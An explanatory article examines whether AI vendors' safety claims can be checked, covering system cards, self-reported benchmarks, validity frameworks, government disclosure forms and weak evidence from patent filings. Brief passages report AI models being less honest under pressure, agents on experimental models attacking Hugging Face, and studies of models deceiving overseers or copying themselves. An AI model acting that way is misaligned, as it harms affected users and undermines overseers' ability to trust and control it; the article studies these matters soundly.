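# Can safety claims in AI vendor whitepapers be checked? Patent filings, self-reported benchmarks, internal simulations and independent verification

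## What does an AI vendor whitepaper offer as evidence of safety?

A whitepaper is a document that a company publishes, without outside review, to describe and promote its own technology. The name comes from British government policy reports of the early twentieth century. Since the 1990s, businesses have produced large numbers of whitepapers as sales documents. Typically a marketing team, or a writer it hires, interviews the company's executives, selects facts that favour the product and argues that the reader should buy it.

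Companies that sell artificial intelligence often make safety claims in whitepapers, product pages and longer technical reports. A safety claim states that a system avoids or prevents some harm, or does so at a stated rate. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, or a coding assistant might delete a customer's files. The vendors include both one-person firms that sell software to city governments and large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models. Anyone outside the company who wants to check such a claim usually starts with little more than the company's own account.

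### Whitepapers and the documents that resemble them

Similar language about safety appears in several kinds of document, which differ in who writes them, who checks them and what happens when they contain a mistake.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitepaper | The vendor, often its marketing staff | Nobody outside the company | The vendor can revise or withdraw it; a regulator may sue over misleading claims |
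| System card | The model's developer | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers | The developer issues a correction; some false statements carry legal penalties |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Researchers, who may work for the vendor | Referees whom a journal or conference chooses | The journal prints a correction or retracts the paper |
| Patent | The inventor, usually through an attorney | A patent examiner, if the application gets that far | The patent office refuses the application, or a later challenge cancels the patent |
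| Audit report | An outside auditor | The auditor; the company may correct factual errors | The auditor's reputation suffers, and in licensed professions its licence is at risk |

The closest equivalent to a vendor whitepaper is the system card, a developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and includes unfavorable results. For instance, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, and it was less honest under pressure. Still, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, though it also brought in outside testers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It generally took the figures for competitors' models from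 the competitors' publications or public leaderboards.

The developer also issues the corrections to a system card. Anthropic released the card for the previous generation, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Two days later it corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name and changed the setting at which it had reported Fable 5's best result on one test. A log at the front of that earlier *System Card* (2026) lists the changes. A whitepaper's publisher may also keep such a log, but no editor or referee requires it to.

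The law has begun to regulate what the largest developers publish. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025 and archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report with each new model. A system card can satisfy this requirement. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. The rule would not cover a false claim about the everyday accuracy of a medical chatbot, or most claims by a small vendor that only uses another company's model in its product.

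Older laws can apply more broadly. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which it tests models. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

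### What vendors point to

Here is an invented specimen, from no real company, that packs the usual ingredients into one sentence:

> "Our patent-pending safety layer blocked 99.9% of harmful outputs in 10,000 simulated conversations and ranks first on a public safety benchmark."

"Patent-pending" refers to a patent filing, which is any application to a patent office, whether or not the office has examined or granted it. In it, the inventor describes the technology and states which parts should be the inventor's exclusive property.

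The first kind of evidence in a vendor whitepaper is a benchmark result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. A simple safety benchmark might consist of a thousand harmful requests and a rule for deciding whether the system refused each one. Vendors often run these tests on their own products and publish the scores.

The 10,000 conversations are an internal simulation: a test in an artificial setting that the vendor built and ran itself. OpenAI reported a real one in its September 2026 safety overview of the model GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. (Misaligned behaviour is, roughly, behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended.)

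Vendors also make claims about performance, which are different from claims about safety. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of disclosure forms from vendors that sell to US local governments, reports that one company advertised a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure has no bearing on safety, because a tool could cut report-writing time by 90 percent and still put false statements into the reports.

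A comparative claim ranks a system against others, most boldly by calling it the "safest". The comparison may be narrower than it sounds. For example, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "our most robust model to date" on one test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document to hijack a model), but this compares it only with Anthropic's own earlier models.

An absolute claim allows no exceptions. A vendor makes one when it writes that its product "cannot" leak data. Another company in the same study promises a design that "ensures you can use AI safely, responsibly, and ethically". A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and no finite number of successful tests can prove it. The invented example makes a safety claim and a comparative claim. It stops just short of an absolute claim, but a hurried buyer could easily read "99.9%" as "always".

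### Why outsiders depend on the vendor's account

Public purchasing is the clearest case of buyers relying on vendors' own tests. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) instructs federal agencies that buy language models to request model, system or data cards from the vendor. It notes that these often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of bias tests, also run by the vendor. The memo covers truthfulness and political neutrality, a narrower subject than safety, but a safety officer at the same agency would receive the same cards. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, criticised the policy for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

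State and local governments are in a weaker position, since many have few technical staff. The GovAI Coalition, a group of such governments, created an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors, and more than 300 public bodies now use it. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Officials often wanted the form to support their risk assessments, while vendors often treated it as a chance to attract customers. Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results. Vendors could not have filled some of the gaps, because many build on a larger company's model, such as GPT-4, and had never been told what was in its training data.

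Regulators also rely on company documents. Under SB 53, large developers design their own assessments of the risk from using their models internally and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Investors and insurers also have a financial stake in this information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some insurers exclude AI harms from coverage altogether, partly because nobody understands the risks well enough to price them. They also describe a problem of adverse selection, in which the market rewards careless developers. A careful developer spends money on safety work, a careless one makes similar claims for less, and customers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful one more.

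Outsiders can try to test a publicly sold product themselves, but the vendor sets the terms. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to independent researchers. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research, so researchers who probed a model for failures risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The same companies promoted their systems as safe based on internal red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, but did not release evaluations that others could rerun.

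In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration argued that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. It also acknowledged that compulsory certification before release could favour large established firms, which can afford it more easily than start-ups can.

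### Why some secrecy is legitimate

Vendors have good reasons to withhold some of the evidence, the most familiar being competition. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues "That's our edge" about the methods it would keep off a FactSheet. Another worried that rivals could use public-records laws to request whatever it had sent to a government office. Small firms worried most about this, since few have lawyers to work out what they can safely disclose.

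Vendors also withhold evidence for security reasons, since publishing it could hurt people other than the vendor. A full description of how a filter detects requests for help with a biological weapon would also show people how to get past it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for this reason. Privacy also limits what vendors can publish. A company that tested a diagnostic tool on hospital records, or a chatbot on its users' private conversations, generally cannot post that material online.

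Lawmakers have accepted these arguments within limits. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. OMB likewise advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves.

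None of this makes an undisclosed result more likely to be true, but it does mean that remedies other than full publication are worth considering. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a trusted outsider sees the private evidence and publishes a conclusion.

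### Reproduction, replication, verification and audit

People use several words loosely for checking a vendor's claim, and the differences between them are large. The invented safety layer can illustrate each.

The 99.9% figure begins as a **self-reported result**, one that the party that benefits from it both measured and published.

**Reproduction** means getting the same result again using the original materials and method. An outsider would run the vendor's 10,000 conversations through the same version of the safety layer, score the outputs with the same code, and check whether the result was again 99.9%. **Replication** means testing the same claim with new data or a newly built test. For example, the outsider would write 10,000 new conversations and count the harmful outputs that got through.

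These meanings broadly follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which defines the two words because scientific fields were using them in different and sometimes contradictory ways. According to the report, a reproduction should often match the original almost exactly, while replication is a matter of degree. A failed replication does not necessarily mean that anybody made a mistake, since the new data may have revealed a real source of variation. Reproduction has its own weakness, because an outsider who reruns the vendor's conversations will get the same flattering number if those conversations were too easy.

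**Independent verification** is a check by a party that the vendor does not control and that has enough access to discover whether the claim is false. For example, a hospital considering buying the safety layer might hire a university laboratory to attack it and report whatever it finds. The definition excludes a consultant who reads only the whitepaper, who may be independent but has no means of discovering an error, and the vendor's own engineers, who have the access but work for the vendor. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" by itself more broadly, for confirming whether any specific claim, commitment or property is true, and reserve "evaluation" for measuring or analysing what a system or organisation is like.

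An **audit** is broader than a check on one number. They define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor of the safety layer's maker might read the logs of every simulation the company ran, including any it left out of the whitepaper, and check that customers receive the version the company tested.

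## What must a claim state before anyone can check it?

Suppose a hospital hires a university laboratory to test the invented safety layer. The vendor's sentence doesn't specify which version of the product to install, which outputs count as harmful or what sort of conversations to try, so the researchers would have to guess. If they measured 97 percent instead of 99.9, the vendor could answer that they had guessed wrong, and nobody could show otherwise.

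*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing what a test measures as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. In the specimen, the instances are single outputs, the concept is harmfulness that the layer caught, and the amount is 99.9 percent. The vendor does not state the population, which would be the conversations in which it expects the figure to hold. An outsider also needs to know how the vendor ran and scored the test, and what result would count against the claim.

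### The fields of a testable claim

The table splits a testable claim into eight fields and shows how much of each the specimen supplies.

| Field | What an outsider needs to know | What the specimen gives |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Which release, with which settings, on top of which model | "Our safety layer" |
| Property | What counts as a harmful output | "Harmful", undefined |
| Population of cases | Which users, topics and languages the claim covers | 10,000 simulated conversations of unknown origin |
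| Test procedure | How the vendor ran the test, and how many attempts it allowed | Nothing |
| Scoring rule | Who or what decided whether an output was harmful | Nothing |
| Comparison | Better than what, on which test, and when | First place on an unnamed benchmark |
| Uncertainty | How far the figure might move in a new sample | Nothing |
| Refuting result | What finding would lead the vendor to withdraw the claim | Nothing |

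Four fields are empty and the other four are half full. "Patent-pending" fills none of them.

The version matters because vendors update software often, and because a safety layer sits on top of a model that another company may change without notice. Even researchers lose track of versions. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports an audit of a test for AI models that interpret medical images. The audit withdrew a ranking of five models, partly because nobody had recorded exactly which model each provider had supplied. It also withdrew a finding about how Claude behaved under prompts A and B, because both runs had actually used a third prompt, C.

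The word "harmful" could cover insults, wrong drug doses or instructions for making a bomb, and a layer might catch nearly every insult while missing most of the wrong doses. Larger developers leave similar gaps. According to *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for reporting test results, developers often list benchmark names and scores in model releases without saying what each benchmark is meant to measure. The vendor should also report how many harmless outputs the layer blocked, since a layer that blocks everything would catch 100 percent of the harmful ones.

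The vendor also does not say how many harmful outputs the 99.9% is based on. It ran 10,000 conversations, but the figure covers only the harmful outputs. If there were 1,000, the layer missed one. A standard 95% confidence interval, which allows for luck in drawing the sample, would then put the true blocking rate between about 99.4% and 99.997%. With 10,000 harmful outputs and ten misses, the range narrows to roughly 99.8% to 99.95%. Both calculations assume that the cases were independent. If a program generated all the conversations from fifty templates, the effective sample would be much smaller and the ranges wider.

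*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on red teaming, argues that a fair ranking of products requires a test that measures the intended property in each one, so running the same test on all of them is not enough. For example, an automatic grader that searches for the words "I can't help with that" would undercount refusals by a model that declines in other words.

With the fields filled in, the first half of the specimen might read as follows:

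> "In May 2026 we ran version 2.3 of our safety layer, at its default settings, on 2,000 answers that a hospital chatbot had given to patients' questions in English. Two nurses, working independently and following written guidelines, had judged 1,000 of the answers dangerous and 1,000 harmless. The layer blocked 999 of the dangerous answers and 12 of the harmless ones. On the same answers, the chatbot's built-in filter blocked 940 of the dangerous ones and 9 of the harmless ones."

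This claim is much narrower, but a laboratory could test it by collecting 1,000 new dangerous answers from the same chatbot, having nurses label them by the same guidelines, and counting how many the layer missed. If the true blocking rate were 99.9 percent, fewer than one such test in 200 would find five or more misses. A laboratory that found that many would have good grounds to reject the figure, and the vendor could commit to that threshold before the test.

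The vendor can state all this without publishing its source code or the patients' conversations. An advertisement doesn't need to include all eight fields if a buyer can find them in a technical annex. Vague wording is still safer for the company, because a rival or a regulator can prove a precise claim wrong.

### Whether the test supports the claim

A vendor can describe its test completely and still conclude too much from it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) offer a framework for judging whether a test supports a claim, drawn largely from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. Their short guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), reduces the framework to three questions: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match?

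Anyone checking a claim has to decide whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as the share of those 1,000 dangerous answers that the layer blocked. A construct is an abstract quality, such as safety or trustworthiness, that tests can measure only by proxy. The wider the gap between what the vendor measured and what it claims, the more evidence it needs to connect them. Salaudeen and colleagues give an example from medicine. Researchers can count how often a model gives harmful answers in high-stakes medical scenarios and treat the count as a measure of the model's safety in that field. To claim that the model is ready for use in hospitals, they would also need to show that the scenarios cover the range of possible harms and fit medical standards.

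The framework's main worked example, GPQA, is about ability rather than safety. This benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs answer only 65 percent correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. They think a developer would need further evidence to claim that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, and that the claim of general reasoning ability is largely unsupported. A reader who finds a vendor's claim too broad can therefore keep the test and ask what narrower claim it would support.

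They distinguish five kinds of validity, each of which covers a different way for the link between test and claim to fail:

- Content validity is about coverage. If the vendor tested its layer only on insults and bomb-making, the result says little about dangerous medical advice.
- Criterion validity is about agreement with a trusted standard, or with later events. The layer's score would have it if hospitals with higher-scoring versions went on to report fewer injuries from bad advice.
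- Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The radiology audit withdrew a claim that one system "reduces hallucinations" for lack of it. The test had counted disagreements with labels taken from written reports, and nobody had checked the images to see whether the model had made anything up.
- External validity is about whether a result carries over to other settings. A layer that stops simulated patients from getting dangerous advice may do worse with real ones, who misspell drug names and leave out half their symptoms.
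- Consequential validity is about what happens when people act on the result. A hospital that reads "99.9%" might stop having nurses review the chatbot's answers, and patients could end up worse off than before it bought the layer.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied three of these (construct, content and external validity) to 19 studies of whether AI models show dangerous traits, such as deceiving the people who oversee them or copying themselves to other computers. Three of the researchers rated each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. No study achieved high external validity, largely because the experiments put models in artificial situations. The researchers add that it may not be possible to test the most dangerous traits both realistically and responsibly. Most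 of the studies reported signs of danger, but the same weakness affects similar tests in which a vendor reports finding none.

Their results also show how much such ratings depend on the rater. One trait they assessed was situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. They found the evidence confusing, because a model that answers questions about itself correctly may only have memorised the answers. They rated the trait "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The framework helps find the weak point in an argument, but two careful readers may still disagree about how weak it is.

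### How many published claims pass

Two workshop papers from 2026 counted how often AI developers' claims meet standards of this kind. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, and asked whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Using a six-field rubric for reproducibility, Chaudhury found 21 percent of the claims, or about 13, directly verifiable.

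The rest failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, or a lack of access to the material an outsider would need to evaluate the claim. The specimen has all three problems. It leaves "harmful" undefined, omits the scoring rule, and relies on conversations that only the vendor has seen.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers post a short description alongside each model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy:

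| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims did worst of the types Mahule compared. That fits with *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a separate review of 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90 percent of those cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20 percent discussed interpretability, meaning how people can understand why the model gives its answers.

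The 21 and 38.1 percent figures measure different things, and neither is the share of claims that were true. Chaudhury asked whether outsiders could check a claim, while Mahule graded how well the documentation supported it. If a vendor writes "our model refuses all 500 requests in this public file" and offers no evidence, the claim is unsupported, but anyone can check it in an afternoon. Outsiders cannot repeat a careful test on confidential hospital records, though a vendor that describes one may have supported its claim well. The two studies also covered different documents. Chaudhury looked at disclosures by the model developers themselves, whereas Mahule's sample includes HELM reports, whose writers did not build the models.

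Both numbers are rough. If Chaudhury's 61 claims were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 33 percent. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5 to 42.8 percent, calculated by repeatedly resampling the claims, but this accounts only for sampling error and not for judgement in grading. Each study has a single author, and another grader might disagree about which wording is ambiguous. Workshop papers also tend to get lighter review than full conference papers. Still, only a large error would turn either result into a majority of claims passing.

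### What vendors disclose when buyers ask

A buyer can ask a vendor for information it hasn't published. The GovAI Coalition uses its FactSheet to ask vendors, among other things, how they measure performance and what results they currently get. Kuehnert and colleagues scored the 39 completed sheets from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, with 16 sheets getting the top score, but 22 sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

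Of the 21 sheets without performance results, 18 named or alluded to a metric, such as word error rate, but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without a usable description of the test. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so an official could not compare two products even when both had supplied figures. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, not that it is accurate.

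The study cannot show how many of these vendors withheld test results and how many had never run a proper test. The difference matters to a buyer because a confidentiality agreement solves only the problem of withheld results. Some officials did not want the detail. "We don't want to get technical," one told the researchers, adding that they cared about how the product solved the problem. Others looked for security and management certificates, which provide little evidence of how a model behaves.

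Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments should use the FactSheet to start a conversation rather than as an assessment. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who the reviewers are, what share of outputs they read and how often they overrule the system. Several vendors thought openness could win them long-term business, and one official recalled a vendor that did its best to answer because it felt safe in its relationship with the agency. The researchers also recommend independent audits and pilot projects, and advise the coalition against certifying products based on the sheets alone.

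Making disclosure compulsory might not help, because the rule could require the wrong information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is about training data, uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between a disclosure rule's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. For example, a California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain personal information. A patient who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her medical records could not find out from a summary that only confirms the datasets contain some personal information. She would need at least a way to submit a document and learn whether it was in the dataset.

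The same reasoning applies to safety tests. A rule that requires vendors to disclose "performance metrics" can produce a sheet that lists only "word error rate". If lawmakers want buyers to be able to check the result, they have to ask explicitly for the version, the test cases, the procedure and the scoring rule. Shen and colleagues see two ways to make claims easier to check. Companies could be required to reveal more, or researchers could develop technical methods that let outsiders verify a claim while seeing less. The second would suit vendors with real trade secrets, though such methods are still limited for training data. Shen and colleagues also point to an enforcement gap, since even a well-written rule achieves little if nobody checks that the disclosures are accurate.

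### Claims that come with their own check

In mathematics, a company can sometimes publish a claim with everything needed to verify it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results from an unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company also posted proofs for some of them in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. Two days later, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 of the 722 manuscripts had been verified in Lean.

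Mathematicians cannot check every result they rely on themselves, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean removes much of this problem. Its creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that it relies on a small trusted kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects a proof, and that users can export a proof and check it independently. A sceptic can therefore download OpenAI's code and run the check without trusting OpenAI or knowing how its model works. Somebody still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the theorem in the paper, but that is a far smaller job than checking the whole proof.

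Most safety claims cannot take this form, because they concern how people will use a system and what harm will follow, which nobody can derive from axioms. Someone would first have to translate "harmful" into terms a computer can check. *Don't Trust the Process*, a paper on technical methods for verifying AI companies' claims, warns that such translations rest on assumptions that often go unexamined.

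## Does a patent filing show that a safety technology works?

The invented vendor calls its safety layer "patent-pending", which may mean only that the vendor has sent in a description and paid a fee. A buyer may take the term to mean that a government office is checking the technology. Even a granted patent is weak evidence that a product works, because patent examiners read applications and almost never test anything.

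### From provisional application to grant

The cheapest way to start seeking a US patent is to file a provisional application, which secures a filing date for the invention. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) guide *Provisional Application for Patent*, the inventor submits a written description, any drawings needed to understand the invention, a cover sheet and a fee. The application doesn't need formal claims, which are the numbered sentences that define what a patent's owner can stop others from doing. The USPTO does not examine the application on its merits. It lapses after 12 months, and until then the vendor may describe the invention as "patent pending".

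To get a patent, the vendor normally has to file a full ("nonprovisional") application within those 12 months. A full application includes claims, and an examiner will eventually read it. The office usually publishes it 18 months after the earliest filing date, whether or not an examiner has read it by then.

| Stage | What has happened | What it shows | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
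| Provisional application | The vendor has sent in a description and paid a fee | The vendor had written the idea down by that date | Usually nothing |
| Full application | The vendor has added claims and asked for examination | The vendor thought the idea worth more money | Nothing at first |
| Publication | The office has released the application on schedule | What the vendor says it invented | The application and the correspondence with the examiner |
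| Grant | An examiner has accepted the claims | The vendor can sue others for using the claimed invention | The patent and its full file |

A whitepaper can cite a filing from any of these stages. *Beyond Probabilistic AI*, for example, presents an offline "deterministic AI operating system" for safety-critical uses. It appeared on November 30, 2025, and cites a full US application filed five days earlier, which an examiner is very unlikely to have opened by then. Unless the application builds on an earlier one, the patent office would not normally publish it until May 2027.

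US law penalises false use of the phrase "patent pending". Under section 292 of the Patent Act, it is an offence to mark or advertise a product this way to deceive the public when no application is pending. The fine is up to $500 per offence. Since 2011 only the federal government has been able to sue for the fine, though a competitor can claim damages if the false marking has hurt its business. A customer cannot sue under this section, even if the vendor's provisional application has lapsed. The offence does not depend on performance, so a vendor can truthfully call a filter "patent pending" while its application is live, even if the filter does not work.

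### What an examiner checks

An examiner compares the claims with earlier patents and publications to check that the invention is new and would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. The invention must also have a specific, substantial and credible use (utility), and the application must describe it well enough for a skilled person to make and use it without undue experimentation (enablement).

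The utility and enablement requirements mean that an invention must work, but examiners presume that it does. USPTO's *2164.07 Relationship of Enablement Requirement to Utility Requirement of 35 U.S.C. 101*, a section of the examiners' manual, places the burden on examiners to give a reasonable basis for concluding that an invention doesn't work. In guidance on utility, USPTO tells its staff not to call an invention "incredible" lightly, because such cases are rare. Its examples of incredible inventions include a perpetual motion machine, a method of controlling ageing and a device that changes the taste of food with a magnetic field. An examiner would have no such reason to doubt a filter for chatbot outputs.

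The office once gave a practical reason for this trust. In 1981 it told applicants that examiners have "relatively little or no resources to test the veracity" of what they submit. *Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) recounts that the office deleted this explanation nine months later, along with most of the new rule it belonged to. The office later said the text "went further than was intended".

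Freilich, a law professor, also describes the case of Hwang Woo-Suk, whose team announced in *Science* in 2005 that it had cloned human embryos. The data were fake, and the journal retracted the paper. Almost ten years later, Hwang received a US patent on the same technique. A stem cell scientist told the *New York Times* that her first reaction was "You can't patent something that doesn't exist." Freilich calls this reaction sensible but legally incorrect.

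In *Newman v. Quigg*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1989, a national laboratory tested the invention. Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied in 1979 for a patent on a machine that he said put out more energy than it took in. The patent office refused because such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, and Newman sued. People with technical training gave sworn statements supporting him, and the special master in the case, a former head of the patent office, found the evidence for the machine overwhelming.

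The judge did not accept that finding and ordered Newman to give the machine to the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory. Its engineers tested the machine in 1986 and found that, under every condition they tried, it put out less energy than it took in. Newman objected that they had spoiled the test by grounding the device, but he lost in the trial court and again on appeal.

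The special master had relied on paperwork and expert opinion, much as a whitepaper's reader has to, and a measurement overturned his conclusion. But that measurement required an apparent breach of the laws of physics, a lawsuit and a court order. According to the manual that Freilich quotes, the office does not ordinarily require even a working model, except in cases involving perpetual motion.

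### Experiments that nobody ran

Patents may also include "prophetic examples", which are experiments that the inventor did not carry out, with predicted or simulated results. Freilich traces the practice to early twentieth-century chemistry patents. Inventors could already patent a machine from a drawing, without building it, and chemists argued that they should be able to patent a reaction they had not yet run.

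A patent on treating pain with Botox contains both kinds of example. One uses the past tense to describe a real experiment in which researchers injected rats, which then showed less pain. Another uses the present tense to describe a predicted case, in which a 46-year-old woman's arthritic shoulder pain eases within a week of an injection and the relief lasts from about two to six months.

Applicants choose the tense of prophetic examples deliberately. USPTO's notice *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021) reminds them not to use the past tense for predicted results. Anyone who knowingly writes that an experiment "was conducted" when it was not commits fraud, and Freilich notes that a court can then refuse to enforce the whole patent. However, the notice confirms that applicants need not guarantee that a prophetic example works, and that examiners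 do not normally question reported results without a reasonable basis. It recommends labelling prophetic examples, but Freilich had proposed two years earlier that the office make labels compulsory and require inventors to explain why they expect the result.

Freilich used the tense rule to count prophetic examples by computer. Her program searched about 12.3 million examples in more than 2.2 million US patents and applications in chemistry and biology. In the granted patents, 17 percent of the examples were prophetic. Of the patents with examples, 24 percent had both real and prophetic ones, and another 6 percent had only prophetic ones. A patent agent checked 100 of the program's classifications and disagreed with nine. In six of the nine, the program had classified a prophetic example as real, so the true share is probably a little above 17 percent.

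Precise numbers in a patent don't show that an experiment took place. Freilich read 1,000 randomly chosen prophetic examples, which describe experiments that have not been carried out, and found that 41 percent gave detailed results, usually with numbers.

Freilich reports that 99 percent of scientific articles citing prophetic examples treat them as fact. The figure comes from a sample of 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples. For each patent, Freilich checked whether the first citing publication listed by Google Scholar made clear that the work was hypothetical, and 99 did not. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be as low as about 95 percent. Some of these articles mentioned the patent only in passing, as a source for a known method, so they left its status unclear but did not necessarily repeat an invented result. The one author who did make clear that the work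 was hypothetical was an inventor on 34 patents and applications.

Freilich did not test whether the predictions in prophetic examples were accurate. She argues that many are probably wrong, partly because owners abandon patents with prophetic examples more often than other patents, though she acknowledges they might have other reasons. Small companies and other small applicants accounted for only 13 percent of the prophetic examples, so the practice isn't used mainly by firms that cannot afford a laboratory.

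These figures cover chemistry and biology, and there seems to be no comparable count for software or AI. In an earlier draft of the article, Freilich wrote that fictional experiments certainly occur in other industries. The published version explains that her method would miss them in computer patents, which often describe versions of an invention that nobody has built but by convention don't put these in a separate section of examples. Patent law also requires less proof in computing than in chemistry, because it treats computing as a "predictable" field, in which an engineer can work out from a description how a variation would behave. That is reasonable for a sorting algorithm but much less so for a safety layer built on a language model, since nobody can work out from a diagram what share of harmful outputs it will catch.

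The AI safety patent US 12,608,476 contains no experiments. The USPTO granted it in April 2026, and it belongs to a Wyoming company called The Crown and the Cross. It covers a gate between an AI agent and the hardware or network that the agent tries to use. Before the agent can act, the gate checks a sealed set of rules against a tamper-evident log, confirms that the agent has a valid licence and enough approvals, and issues a short-lived permit. The design is "fail-closed", meaning that the gate blocks the action if any check fails.

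The inventor, Yong Bok Lee, reports no test of the gate. The patent includes sample log records with values such as a "drift score" of 0.07 and a "replay score" of 0.02. Lee labels them illustrative, but a reader who skips to the numbers could mistake them for measurements. The patent also leaves whoever installs the system to set the important thresholds, such as how far an agent may drift from its mission before it loses its privileges.

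An engineer could predict from this description that a correctly built gate would block an agent without a permit, but not how many harmful actions would pass all the checks or how many harmless ones the gate would stop.

### The Theranos patents

Theranos, a blood-testing company, is a well-known case of patents lending credibility to a technology that did not work. In 2003, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, filed her first patent application, for a device that would monitor a patient's blood and release a drug in response. The USPTO granted the patent in 2007, but Theranos never brought such a device to market. The company turned to machines that it said could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and it obtained dozens more patents.

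In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Theranos ran only a small share of its tests on its own machine and most of the rest on conventional equipment. The next year the company voided two years of results from its machines. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

Daniel Nazer, a lawyer who had campaigned for patent reform, argued in *Ars Technica* in 2019 that the patent office had given Theranos patents without finding out whether the inventions worked. On this view, the system rewards whoever files first, even if they can't carry out their idea, and a company that later gets something similar to work may have to pay them. The patents can also impress investors who assume that somebody has checked the inventions work.

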